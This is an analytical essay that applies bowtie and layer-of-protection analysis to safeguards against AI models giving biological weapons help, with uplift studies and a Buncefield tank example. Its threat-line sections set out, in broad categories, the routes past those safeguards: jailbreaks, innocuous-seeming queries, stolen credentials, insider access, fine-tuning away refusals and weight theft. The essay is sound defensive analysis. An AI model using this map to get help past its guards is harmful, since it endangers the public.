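# A worked bowtie for AI assistance with biological weapons: threats, preventive barriers and which barriers deserve credit

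## What a bowtie is and when a safeguard counts as a barrier

A bowtie is a diagram that safety engineers use to show how people could lose control of something dangerous, and the safety measures against it. The loss of control is in the middle. Lines run into it from the left, one for each way it could happen, and lines run out to the right, one for each kind of harm that could follow. The safety measures are drawn on the lines. The two fans of lines make the diagram look like a bowtie.

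The method comes from the chemical and oil industries. Its earliest known mention is in course notes from ICI, the British chemical company, for a lecture on hazard analysis at the University of Queensland. Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book*, date its wider use to the aftermath of the 1988 fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, when a public inquiry criticised how poorly the industry understood its own hazards. Shell developed the method further and wrote the first software for it. Aviation, rail, mining, nuclear power and healthcare have since adopted it.

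The hazard in later sections is an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon. AI companies publish long accounts of their safeguards against this. The accounts are hard to judge because some safeguards could stop an attempt outright, others only keep another safeguard working, and several may fail together. Process engineers faced the same problem decades ago and wrote rules for it. The rules are easiest to learn from the engineers' own example, a petrol tank that overflows.

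### The parts of the diagram, on an overfilling tank

On 11 December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, a fuel depot in England. The vapour exploded, and the fire engulfed 20 large tanks and burned for five days. Nobody died because it was a Sunday morning, but 43 people had minor injuries and the accident cost around £1 billion. Most teaching examples since then are versions of Buncefield. *Visualising Risk Reduction* (Chambers, McCulloch and Li, 2024) uses a fictitious site that draws on past accidents. Its tank is 6 metres high and 60 metres across, and fills from another company's pipeline at 300 cubic metres an hour. Railway tracks, roads and industrial units surround it.

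The hazard is the thing that can do harm if control is lost, here the petrol in the tank. People usually keep a hazard on purpose. A good description gives its scale and setting, so Manton and colleagues recommend writing "storing 50 tons of LPG in a bullet" (a pressure vessel for liquefied gas) rather than just "LPG".

The top event is the moment when control of the hazard is lost. For the tank, that is when petrol comes over the rim. Nothing has caught fire yet and there is still time to act, so the top event goes in the middle of the diagram instead of the explosion.

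Consequences come after the top event, on the right. At the fictitious site they are a fire that could kill up to two people, a vapour cloud explosion that could kill up to 50, and a spill that could reach rivers or groundwater.

A threat is a cause on the left that would bring about the top event by itself if no barrier stopped it. "A delivery larger than the space left in the tank" is a threat, but a broken alarm is not, because it cannot overfill a tank that nobody is filling. Manton and colleagues make the same point with a car. Its brakes may fail, but there is no loss of control if it is standing in a garage, so the threat is driving at speed. "Operator error" does not qualify either, because it is too vague for anyone to say what would stop it, as Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017) explain in *Representing Human Factors in Bow Ties as per the new CCPS/EI Book*. The route from one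 threat to the top event, with the barriers along it, is called a threat line.

A preventive barrier sits on a threat line and can by itself stop the threat from reaching the top event. The tank has two obvious ones. When the petrol passes a set level, an alarm sounds and an operator stops the flow. If that fails, a separate sensor at a higher level closes the inlet valve automatically. Barriers on the right-hand side limit the damage after the top event, as the wall around the tank does by holding spilled petrol.

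A degradation factor is a condition that makes a barrier fail or weaken, such as the level sensor drifting out of calibration or the operator missing this alarm because there are too many to deal with. A degradation control is a measure against that condition, such as scheduled calibration. It goes on a side branch off the barrier, never on the threat line, because calibrating a sensor does not itself stop petrol from overflowing. Buncefield's automatic overfill switch did not work on the day because workers had not returned it to service correctly after maintenance a few months earlier.

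### The rules for barriers

For years each company drew bowties by its own rules, and Manton and colleagues judged that the quality ranged from excellent to abysmal. In 2018 the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American chemical engineering body, and Britain's Energy Institute published a common set of rules in *Bow Ties in Risk Management*. Its central rule is that a barrier must be effective, independent and auditable.

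An effective barrier can stop the threat completely on its own. It must be both strong enough and fast enough. A valve that takes an hour to close is not a barrier if the tank overflows in ten minutes. Barriers are independent, according to the glossary in the CCPS book, if no significant failure mode would degrade two or more of them on a line at once. Each barrier must also be independent of the threat. A barrier is auditable if someone can check that it works. Wolters Kluwer's *Play by the rules* (2022), a guide from a company that sells bowtie software, defines the test as whether there is a way to confirm that the barrier performs on demand.

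Independence is the easiest of the three to get wrong. The site in the 2024 case study relies on one automatic gauge for all its tank-level alerts and alarms. An analyst might draw "operator watches the level" and "alarm sounds at high level" as two barriers, but if both readings come from that gauge, a stuck gauge defeats both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

An active barrier, one that has to do something when a threat arrives, must also have a part that detects the problem, a part that decides what to do and a part that acts. In the automatic trip, these are a level sensor, a logic controller and a valve. People can fill any of the three roles, and an operator who spots a leak while walking the site, decides to shut down and closes a valve by hand fills all of them. An alarm alone only detects the problem, so it isn't a barrier until it is combined with the operator's response.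 A valve alone isn't a barrier either. Passive barriers, such as walls, are exempt because the designer did the detecting and deciding when choosing to build them.

These rules exclude much of what organisations like to put on a bowtie. Training, audits, maintenance programmes and written policies do not stop petrol by themselves. Many of them still matter a great deal, and Manton and colleagues say that moving training off the threat line does not reduce its importance. An operator who does not know what the alarm means will not respond to it. But training works only through the barrier it supports, so it prevents nothing if that barrier is missing. Wolters Kluwer's guide applies the rules to an existing tank diagram that listed a high-level trip, periodic inspection of the trip's valve and overhaul of the same valve as three separate barriers. The guide merges them into one, an independent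 high-level trip.

### Why more barriers on paper can mean less safety

Without such rules, a bowtie can list too many barriers. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (Johnson, Manton and colleagues, 2018), a conference paper by members of the committee behind the book of the same title, reproduces a drilling contractor's bowtie for well control with 20 supposed preventive barriers and 32 on the other side. The contractor had included everything with any connection to the top event. Managers who see 20 barriers conclude that an accident would need 20 failures, and they may keep operating when the two or three measures that could actually stop the threat are out of order.

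Once an analyst applies the rules, a threat line typically has one to five barriers. Johnson and colleagues find four on the line for excess pressure, the most common threat line in a bowtie for leaks from process equipment. They would count a fifth only if the control system and the alarm had separate instruments.

A bowtie can overstate protection even when the barriers on a line are sorted correctly. *Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers* (2013), a conference abstract that argued for formal rules before the book existed, points out that barriers drawn as separate can depend on the same safety culture and management. For example, a company that cuts its maintenance budget weakens all of its equipment at once.

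Some safety researchers object to the bowtie form itself. Nancy Leveson and Erik Hollnagel have argued that accidents in complex systems come from interactions among many parts, which a model of one event leading to the next misses. CCPS answers that a bowtie makes no assumption about how barriers come to fail, and that the causes of each failure can be arbitrarily complex. That answer is fair for a petrol tank but less complete when the threat is a person, because a determined misuser may look for the line with the fewest barriers.

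### Credit and layer-of-protection analysis

The rules determine whether a measure counts as a barrier, but not how much credit it deserves. CCPS treats the bowtie as a qualitative tool, and Johnson and colleagues discourage elaborate scoring of barriers, which takes a lot of time and can be gamed. For numerical estimates, engineers use a companion method from the 1990s called layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), LOPA uses conservative rules to combine estimates of how often a cause occurs, how likely each protection layer is to fail and how severe the result would be.

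The central quantity is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a barrier does not work when a threat reaches it. A PFD of 0.1 means that the barrier fails one time in ten. For a single threat line the calculation is one multiplication:

frequency of the top event = frequency of the threat × PFD of barrier 1 × PFD of barrier 2 × … 

The frequencies for the separate threats then add up to the total frequency of the top event. Chambers and colleagues do this calculation for their tank, using failure figures from an earlier review of real sites.

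| Threat | Times per year | PFD of each credited barrier | Overflows per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery too large for the tank | 1 | alarm and operator 0.3; automatic trip 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Petrol goes to the wrong tank | 0.8 | route check 0.3; alarm and operator 0.5; automatic trip 0.01 | 0.0012 |
| Manual isolation valve fails | 0.1 | alarm and operator 0.5; automatic trip 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Nobody stops the supply in time | 1 | alarm and operator 0.3; automatic trip 0.01 | 0.003 |
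| All four | 2.9 | | 0.0077 |

The tank would overflow about three times a year with no barriers and about once in 130 years with them. Nearly all of that protection comes from the automatic trip, which appears on every line. Without the trip, as was in effect the case at Buncefield, the same calculation gives 0.77 overflows a year.

The table omits two measures at the site that seem directly relevant to oversized deliveries. Staff calculate the free space in the tank before a delivery, and an operator checks the level during it. Chambers and colleagues give each measure a PFD of 1, which leaves the result unchanged. In LOPA terms, these checks get no credit. Credit is the risk reduction that a reviewer lets a barrier count for in the argument, and it can be much less than what the barrier achieves. The operator's check may well catch most overfills, but the site has no rigorous evidence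 that it does, so the argument can't rely on it. If the site validated the check, it could claim a PFD of 0.1, and the figure for oversized deliveries would fall from 0.003 to 0.0003.

Analysts usually claim a modest probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, a tenfold reduction in risk, for a barrier that depends on people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives the same figure as the typical assumption for an operator failing to take the correct action on demand in a well-designed system. This value is easier to assign than to justify. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), two of whom were among the originators of layer of protection analysis (LOPA), set out the requirements a layer must meet in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*. Their main complaint is that analysts pick values from a list and never check them against their own plant.

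They first require that the number cover the whole barrier, including everything that could disable it. One example is a safety valve that opens when pressure in a vessel gets too high. Several companies found that the valve itself failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time, and that someone had left a neighbouring shut-off valve closed, which disables the safety valve completely, between 1% and 4% of the time, even where a tag recorded it as sealed open. The committee writing the industry's guidelines therefore set the PFD of the whole arrangement at 0.1, which gives it a tenfold credit, although the safety valve alone might have deserved a hundredfold one. That value applies until a site either proves by independent audit that the shut-off valve is wrongly left closed less than 0.5% of the time or installs something more reliable than a tag.

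The layer must also be independent of the others. Bridges and colleagues have seen organisations model one system, with two sensors and two valves but a single controller, as two systems, which gives a better number by ignoring the shared controller. They also say that the same shift or work team cannot count twice in one scenario. Where layers are not independent, they consider it invalid to simply multiply the layers' failure probabilities, and say the analyst needs a method that can represent the shared failure, such as a fault tree.

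A barrier's claimed failure rate also needs evidence. A published rate may not hold locally, since a valve in clean gas lasts much longer than one in acid. Anyone who claims a better figure than the published data must defend it statistically and in writing. The owner has to maintain the barrier well enough to sustain the figure, test it, and keep records that others audit. If the site's own tests show worse performance, those results replace the published figure. The same rules apply to human responses, but Bridges and colleagues report that most companies they deal with have no programme for testing how staff respond to critical alarms.

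Even after all this, the answer is only good to an order of magnitude, and practice has often fallen short of the rules. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven studies that fuel storage companies had submitted to the British regulator after Buncefield. Most used some data that was inappropriate or highly uncertain. Some handled dependencies between causes and protection layers inconsistently, and only one tested how much changing an assumption would affect its result. These companies had decades of operating experience with tanks and valves, whereas AI safeguards have a few years of history and face people who are trying to defeat them, so any PFD for an AI safeguard is much less certain. The arithmetic is still useful for showing which assumption a safety argument depends on, but its output is not a measured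 risk.

### Terms for the AI case

Applying the method to AI models instead of petrol requires five terms. Model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging input so that a model gives help its safeguards should have withheld. A classifier guard is a separate automated system that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block or reroute them.

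The rules carry over quite directly to AI. A classifier guard has the same parts as the automatic trip on the tank, because it scans requests, identifies dangerous ones and blocks them. A usage policy that forbids work on weapons has none of these parts, so it falls into the same category as the training manuals. The process safety consultancy Primatech notes that the same safeguard may qualify as a protection layer in one scenario and not in another. For example, a guard that runs on a company's servers can't block requests to a copy of the model running elsewhere.

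The bowtie in the following sections covers only the left half, from the threats to the moment when a model gives someone actionable help towards a biological weapon. It leaves out the right half, which covers what that person could then do and what might still stop them. The diagram is original and based on public documents, and no AI developer has endorsed it. It describes the threats and the ways around the barriers only in broad categories.

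## Choosing the hazard and the top event

A bowtie starts with the hazard and the top event. A full petrol tank is an obvious hazard, but for years it was reasonable to doubt that an AI model could help anyone make a biological weapon. Developers could make an inability argument, which is that the model does not know enough to make a difference, so little depends on whether its safeguards work. This bowtie would be unnecessary if that were still true, but Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, no longer rely on this argument for their strongest models.

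### Why developers assume the hazard is present

Anthropic gave up the inability argument in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against misuse for weapons. It had not shown that the model was dangerous, but it explains in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that better test results meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background who were trying to develop such weapons.

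Anthropic now calls this level of ability CB-1, for chemical and biological. A model has it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the September document that reports the model's test results, gives the company's judgment in two slightly different ways. The summary says that the model has CB-1 capabilities. The wording in the body is closer to the evidence. It says that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold, and that Anthropic has "conservatively treated" earlier, less capable models as passing it.

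A higher threshold, CB-2, applies to a model that could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 falls short of this threshold because it has few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgment and tends to make mistakes that only experts catch. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but complained that Anthropic had not said what score would have changed the verdict. This bowtie covers only the biological half of CB-1.

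Anthropic offers the November model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone, and organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company can offer Fable to all users because its safeguards are strong. This is a clear sign that the safety argument now rests on safeguards rather than on what the model cannot do.

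OpenAI's position is similar. Its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, a threshold close to CB-1. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated both of its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, High for biology and chemistry. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra independently before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model with mixed results compared with earlier models and no distinct step change.

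Google DeepMind relied on the inability argument for longer. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, it judged that the model gave accurate and occasionally actionable information but did not reach the company's first threshold, which concerns significant help to people with low to medium resources. The report predates the company's current models.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) says that whether a particular model has crossed the capability threshold is "less load-bearing" once the company has put the matching protections in place. This is reasonable, but it means that any weakness in those protections matters more.

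Developers can also change the thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's August 2026 wording of the novel-weapons threshold covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts, not other ways it might help. He expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, recommends new tests built with third parties, larger studies with human participants and independent risk assessments.

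### The uplift studies

Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than with other available resources, so measuring it requires a comparison group. Anthropic has run several controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

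Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reports a trial in which the internet group scored 25% and the Opus 4 group scored 63%. The second score is 2.53 times the first, just under Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. Plans written with Claude had substantially fewer critical failures, but every plan still had some.

The margin was thin, since the ratio would have been exactly 2.8 if the internet group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%. With that group at 25%, even a perfect score would have given a ratio of only 4. The ratio measures how much better the plans looked to graders, so it doesn't mean that people with Claude were two and a half times as likely to end up with a weapon. Still, a similarly designed experiment in 2023 found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a model.

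Novices gained even more on biology tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) compared novices with language models to novices with only the internet on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts using the internet, and the novices with models beat those experts on three.

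The effect is much smaller in the laboratory, if there is one. Anthropic ran a pilot in 2024 in which participants followed basic biology protocols, some with help from Claude and others with only the internet. It found no evidence of uplift, but there were only eight participants, and both groups did surprisingly well.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a much larger randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together stood in for the work of producing a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. That is about four people against five, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though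 none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that a model made success less likely, to 2.62.

The three ratios come from different models and measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. But the effect seems to shrink as the work moves from the computer to the laboratory.

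### Why plans and laboratory results diverge

Part of the reason is that a rubric adds up points, so a plan that gets nine steps out of ten right receives a high score. In a laboratory, one bad step can ruin the other nine. If a project has ten independent steps, and a novice has a 70% chance of completing each with no second attempts, the chance of finishing is 0.7^10, or about 3%.

By the same arithmetic, an effect too small to detect on single tasks could matter over a whole project. If a model raises the chance of success at each step from 70% to 75%, the chance of finishing doubles to nearly 6%, yet a trial with 150 people would probably miss the increase at any single step. These numbers are illustrative, and real novices can repeat a failed step.

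Novices also have trouble noticing when a model is wrong. People who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model gave optimistic plans and readily revised them when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors, which others carried forward. When Anthropic's own science fellows, who were not weapons specialists, tried to design an agent with the model's help, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

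Using a model well also takes skill. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often scored higher than novices using them. Anthropic reports that performance drops quickly when the user steers the model poorly, and that in many fields models do worse in practice than on tests with clear answers. The company also cannot build the designs its testers produce, so it cannot directly test whether they would work.

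Sceptics have a broader objection that predates language models. Much of what a competent laboratory worker knows is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye that a reaction is ready. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues from historical cases that state programmes and terrorist groups with money, equipment and written instructions still struggled because they lacked this skill or organised their people badly. If she is right, more written instructions from a model would not fix either problem.

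The trial by Hong and colleagues fits this view, since about 19 in 20 novices failed to complete the core tasks whether or not they had a model. So does a 2026 exercise in which five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled model user, used Mythos 5 to develop catastrophic scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but the least on acquisition and production. Anthropic found critical gaps in every plan.

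Anthropic took the good results of both groups in its pilot as a hint that tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle than many people think, although eight people doing basic tasks is very little evidence. A stronger reason to think so is that models can now supply some of the knowledge that used to come only from a colleague in the lab. On a test of practical virology problems, many of them with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while experts answering questions in their own specialities averaged 0.221. Developers are also starting to test whether a model can do laboratory work itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms.

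The sceptics are probably right that planning scores overstate the danger and that most novices would fail even with help. That is not enough to support the inability argument, because a developer who relies on it has to show that the model makes little difference. The results of the best laboratory trial are compatible with anything from a slight reduction in success on a typical task to more than a doubling. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, several generations ago. A large trial of a current model that found no clear benefit, with a narrow range of uncertainty, would be a good reason to reopen the question.

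Assuming that the hazard is present does not imply that a catastrophe is likely. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the company's June and September system cards rated it as low but not negligible. Those ratings take the safeguards into account, so they are not evidence that the safeguards are unnecessary.

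The hazard in this bowtie is a general-purpose AI model, in wide use, that can significantly help people with basic technical training towards making a known biological weapon. Labelling it "AI" or "a dangerous model" on the diagram would be too vague. As with the petrol, people keep such a model on purpose, because much of the same knowledge is useful for medicine and research.

### Three candidates for the top event

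The top event should mark the loss of control and be observable, at least afterwards, and it must come late enough for barriers to act before it. Three candidate wordings are that the model answers one harmful question, that the model gives someone sustained actionable help, and that someone makes a weapon.

"The model answers one harmful question" is the easiest top event to observe, because a developer can run thousands of test questions and count the answers. But one answer is rarely a loss of control. It may contain nothing that isn't in a textbook, and even a useful answer leaves a novice with most of the work to do. Anthropic tests whether a model can help someone through the long series of tasks that a weapon requires, rather than testing single prompts and responses.

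It is also often impossible to tell whether a single question is harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that people who want to misuse a model can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. For that reason, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Treating each bad answer as the top event will push a developer towards similar blocking. That definition also leaves very little room for barriers. Monitoring that spots a pattern over several days would always come too late to prevent the top event, even if it stopped the person long before they learned anything decisive.

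"Someone makes a weapon" has the opposite problem. The developer lost control of the model's help long before that point, so putting it in the centre is like putting the explosion in the centre of the tank diagram. The developer is also unlikely to observe the event, since it happens in a laboratory the company knows nothing about. This wording may also leave too much room for barriers. Checks by DNA suppliers and police investigations would go on the same lines as the model's safeguards, and a developer could end up taking credit for work that others do. The event could also happen without any AI model, so it doesn't mark the loss of control of this hazard. A government that wanted to see all its defences against biological weapons on one page might still prefer this wording.

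The best top event for judging a developer's safeguards is "the model gives someone sustained actionable help towards a biological weapon". At that point, the dangerous ability has reached a person who should not have it, but no weapon exists yet. Refusals, automated checks, identity checks and monitoring can all act before the model gives that help.

A weakness of this wording is that the event can be hard to observe. If the model runs on the developer's servers, reviewers can look at the logs and judge whether the event happened. If someone runs a copy on their own computers, there may be no logs that anyone else can see. A person can also spread the work over several accounts or several companies' models, so that no single company sees enough to recognise it. The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that the event has not happened.

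### What counts as actionable and sustained

Whether petrol has overflowed is clear, but reviewers need definitions of "actionable" and "sustained" to apply those terms consistently.

Help is actionable if the person could use it to take, choose or correct a real step towards a weapon, and could not have got it nearly as easily without the model. This excludes general background, which does not help with a particular step, and specific facts that any web search would find.

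The scale that experts used to rate Mythos 5.1 is a useful guide to what counts as actionable. It runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches, to 4, for insights that few experts could provide. The word "actionable" first appears at 2, for specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and 2 was also the biology experts' median rating. The scale's drawback for CB-1 is that it describes what would help an expert. A score of 1 means a basic synthesis of published work, like what a junior specialist with a year or two of experience could offer. That is of little use to an expert but might help someone with only an undergraduate degree. A reviewer should therefore treat a score of 2 or more as actionable, and consider the likely user when judging each 1.

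Help is sustained if it takes the person through several connected steps of the work. The number of messages is a poor measure of this, because a long conversation can make no progress, and a model working as an agent can work for hours on one instruction and return a plan covering many steps. Steps count together even if the person spreads them over different days or accounts.

Some hypothetical cases show where the definitions draw the line.

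| Case | Actionable | Sustained | Top event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student gets a textbook account of how a disease spreads | No | No | No |
| Someone planning an attack gets one specific answer, then a safeguard blocks the rest | Yes | No | No, but a near miss |
| The same person returns for weeks and gets help with one step after another | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The person spreads those requests over three accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes, though no single account shows it |
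| One instruction to an agent produces usable help with several steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tester in a controlled trial gets such help from a model without safeguards | Yes | Yes | No, because the developer is still in control |
| A vaccine researcher gets detailed help with legitimate work | No | No | No, because none of it is a step towards a weapon |

Near misses are worth recording separately. When a tank at a petrol site fills past its alarm level without overflowing, the operator learns that one barrier has failed and another has worked. A developer can learn the same from a blocked attempt.

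The definition misses the case of someone who has nearly everything they need and could get the one missing piece from a single answer. That person is likely to be an expert, and so is closer to the CB-2 threshold, where a model stands in for rare specialist knowledge. A bowtie for that threat would need a different top event, probably one that a single answer could trigger. The definition's requirement of several steps is less likely to miss a real loss of control when people have only basic training and need help at many points.

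Reviewers will also disagree about what is actionable, even when they are given a scale. Of three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. A developer that classifies incidents should have several people grade each one separately and keep all their scores, because an average would hide such disagreements.

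## Listing the ways the top event could come about

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which uses bowties for flight safety, finds threats by starting from the top event and asking how or why it could occur. Here the question is how someone could get sustained actionable help towards a biological weapon from an AI model. First answers usually mix attackers, tricks, software faults and company mistakes, only some of which are threats.

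### Rules for drawing a threat line

Boult and McCulloch (2017) write in *Introduction to the CCPS / Energy Institute Process Safety book* that a threat must be credible, specific and direct, as well as enough to cause the top event by itself.

"Misuse" and "bad actors" are as vague as "operator error" was for the tank. Wolters Kluwer's *The bowtie method* recommends asking what a person does to cause the top event. One answer is that someone uses a jailbreak to get weapons help from a hosted model (one that runs on the developer's servers).

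Two routes need separate lines only if different barriers could stop them. Without this rule, a request in French would count as a different threat from the same request in English, and the list would never end.

Listing a failed barrier as a threat is a common mistake, according to Wolters Kluwer (2022). "The classifier guard is offline" is a degradation factor, so it belongs on a side branch, like the tank's broken alarm. For human errors, Boult and McCulloch suggest asking which barrier the error would defeat. If a reviewer approves the wrong person for special access, the error defeats vetting, so it goes on vetting's side branch.

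Anthropic draws this boundary differently in its February risk report. If its output guards went down and harmful queries were answered, it would treat the outage as similar to, but worse than, a period when a universal jailbreak is available. That is a sensible way to estimate exposure, but on a bowtie the outage has to be listed under the guard, because it simultaneously weakens every line that relies on the guard.

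Jailbreaks are harder to classify because they act on a barrier. A strict reader could call a jailbreak a degradation factor for refusal training and put it on the line for plain questions. But unlike a tank gauge, which drifts regardless of the size of the next delivery, a person who uses a jailbreak brings the threat and causes the barrier failure at the same time.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose people make 100 attempts, 90 with plain questions and 10 with a jailbreak. Refusal training fails against 1% of the plain questions and 90% of the jailbreaks, and the guard fails against 1% and 30% respectively.

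| | Attempts | Refusal training fails | Guard fails | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 90 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Jailbreak | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Both on one line, with average failure rates | 100 | 0.099 | 0.039 | 0.39 |

Jailbreaks get their own line because averages don't show that both barriers tend to fail against the same people. Two separate lines give about 2.7 successes, while a single line gives 0.39, which is too low by a factor of seven.

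### The seven lines

Applying these rules gives seven threat lines.

- Plain questions from a novice: someone with basic technical training openly asks a hosted model for help and keeps asking. Refusal training and a classifier guard could each stop this, since the requests do not hide their purpose.
- Jailbreak of a hosted model: someone words or arranges requests so that the model gives help it would normally refuse. Refusal training deserves little credit here, so most of the protection has to come from the guard and from monitoring.
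- Harmless-looking questions: someone asks about topics with ordinary scientific uses, and the answers add up to help with a weapon. A check on a single message may find nothing wrong, so a barrier has to look across many messages or block a whole topic.
- Abuse of trusted access: an approved user with relaxed safeguards turns to weapons work, or an outsider uses that person's stolen credentials. The guard may be off by design, which leaves vetting, account security and monitoring.
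- Misuse by staff or contractors: someone who works for the developer, or for one of its suppliers, gets help through internal systems. The checks on customers may not apply there, so hiring checks, limits on internal access and internal logs have to do the work.
- Fine-tuning of open weights: someone downloads a published model and trains away its refusals, or uses a copy that another person has altered. The developer's servers play no part, so its guard and its account checks cannot help.
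- Theft of weights: someone takes the weights of a private model and runs it elsewhere. The main barrier is the security around the weights, because the thief can leave the guard behind and remove the refusals.

A developer's rival can also copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Mowshowitz points out that the copy might keep the dangerous capabilities without the safeguards. Security around the weights does not prevent distillation, so a strict reading of the rules would put it on its own line. It shares a line with theft here because both leave a capable model on computers the developer doesn't control.

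Real attempts can combine routes. Someone might steal a trusted user's credentials and then ask only harmless-looking questions. A reviewer who put this attempt on two lines would count it twice in the total. To avoid that, the reviewer can first ask whose computers the model runs on. If they are not the developer's, the attempt belongs under open weights or theft. If they are, the reviewer can then ask whose access the person is using, which separates trusted users, staff and contractors from everyone else. The wording of the requests decides the line only for ordinary accounts. The attempt with stolen credentials therefore counts as abuse of trusted access, and an employee who takes the weights home counts under theft.

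### Anthropic's threat variants

Anthropic's February report has a comparable list of eight ways someone might get persistent help from a model under its stronger protections.

| Anthropic's variant | Anthropic's judgment | Line on this bowtie |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The person uses a publicly known universal jailbreak | The most likely variant, though such jailbreaks are rare | Jailbreak |
| 2. The person finds a universal jailbreak alone | Plausible, but extensive testing finds few | Jailbreak |
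| 3. The person gets a secret jailbreak from someone else | Unlikely | Jailbreak |
| 4. The person exploits a trusted user's exemption | Unlikely, though not implausible | Trusted access |
| 5. The person steals the weights for private use | Very challenging for most attackers | Theft |
| 6. A thief makes the model widely available, and the person uses it | Unlikely | Theft |
| 7. Redacted | Redacted | Unknown |
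| 8. The person does none of these, and for example asks about seemingly benign topics | Unlikely | Harmless-looking questions |

Anthropic divides jailbreaks by where the person got them, which helps in estimating how often each case occurs. For example, a black-market sale works only if no buyer reports the jailbreak to Anthropic, which pays rewards for such reports. But all three variants have to get past the same guard, so they fit on one line. In the sixth variant, unlike the fifth, Anthropic has a chance to notice that its model is circulating and to act, so a more detailed bowtie might split theft.

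Open weights are missing from Anthropic's list because the report covers the company's own activities, and Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private. Anthropic also judged that the risk would be very low across the industry if every developer had models and practices like its own, but then nobody would publish the weights of a dangerous model. A bowtie for the real industry has to include open weights, because someone who wants help can use any company's model.

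The absence of staff and contractors from Anthropic's February list is more worrying. In August, Anthropic wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). On these platforms, contractors talk to models and rate the answers for training. This route was already open when Anthropic published the list, so a careful developer with full access to its own systems had missed it.

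Asking where the model runs and who can reach it is a better way to start the list than collecting known attacks, which can easily leave out a route that nobody has reported. These questions cover internal systems whether or not anyone has abused them. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) judged in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that public risk scenarios for AI were not yet comprehensive. They also argued that a safety case, a developer's structured argument that its system is safe, is no substitute for building such scenarios.

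### What the redactions hide

Anthropic withheld its seventh variant completely. It also withheld one section of its account of safeguards, an appendix, and one item from its list of recent safeguard changes. An outsider cannot tell whether the withheld safeguard was a response to that variant.

The seventh variant is unlikely to be misuse of the human feedback platforms, given what Anthropic said about them in August. It might be a special case of one of the seven lines, or a route that isn't on this bowtie.

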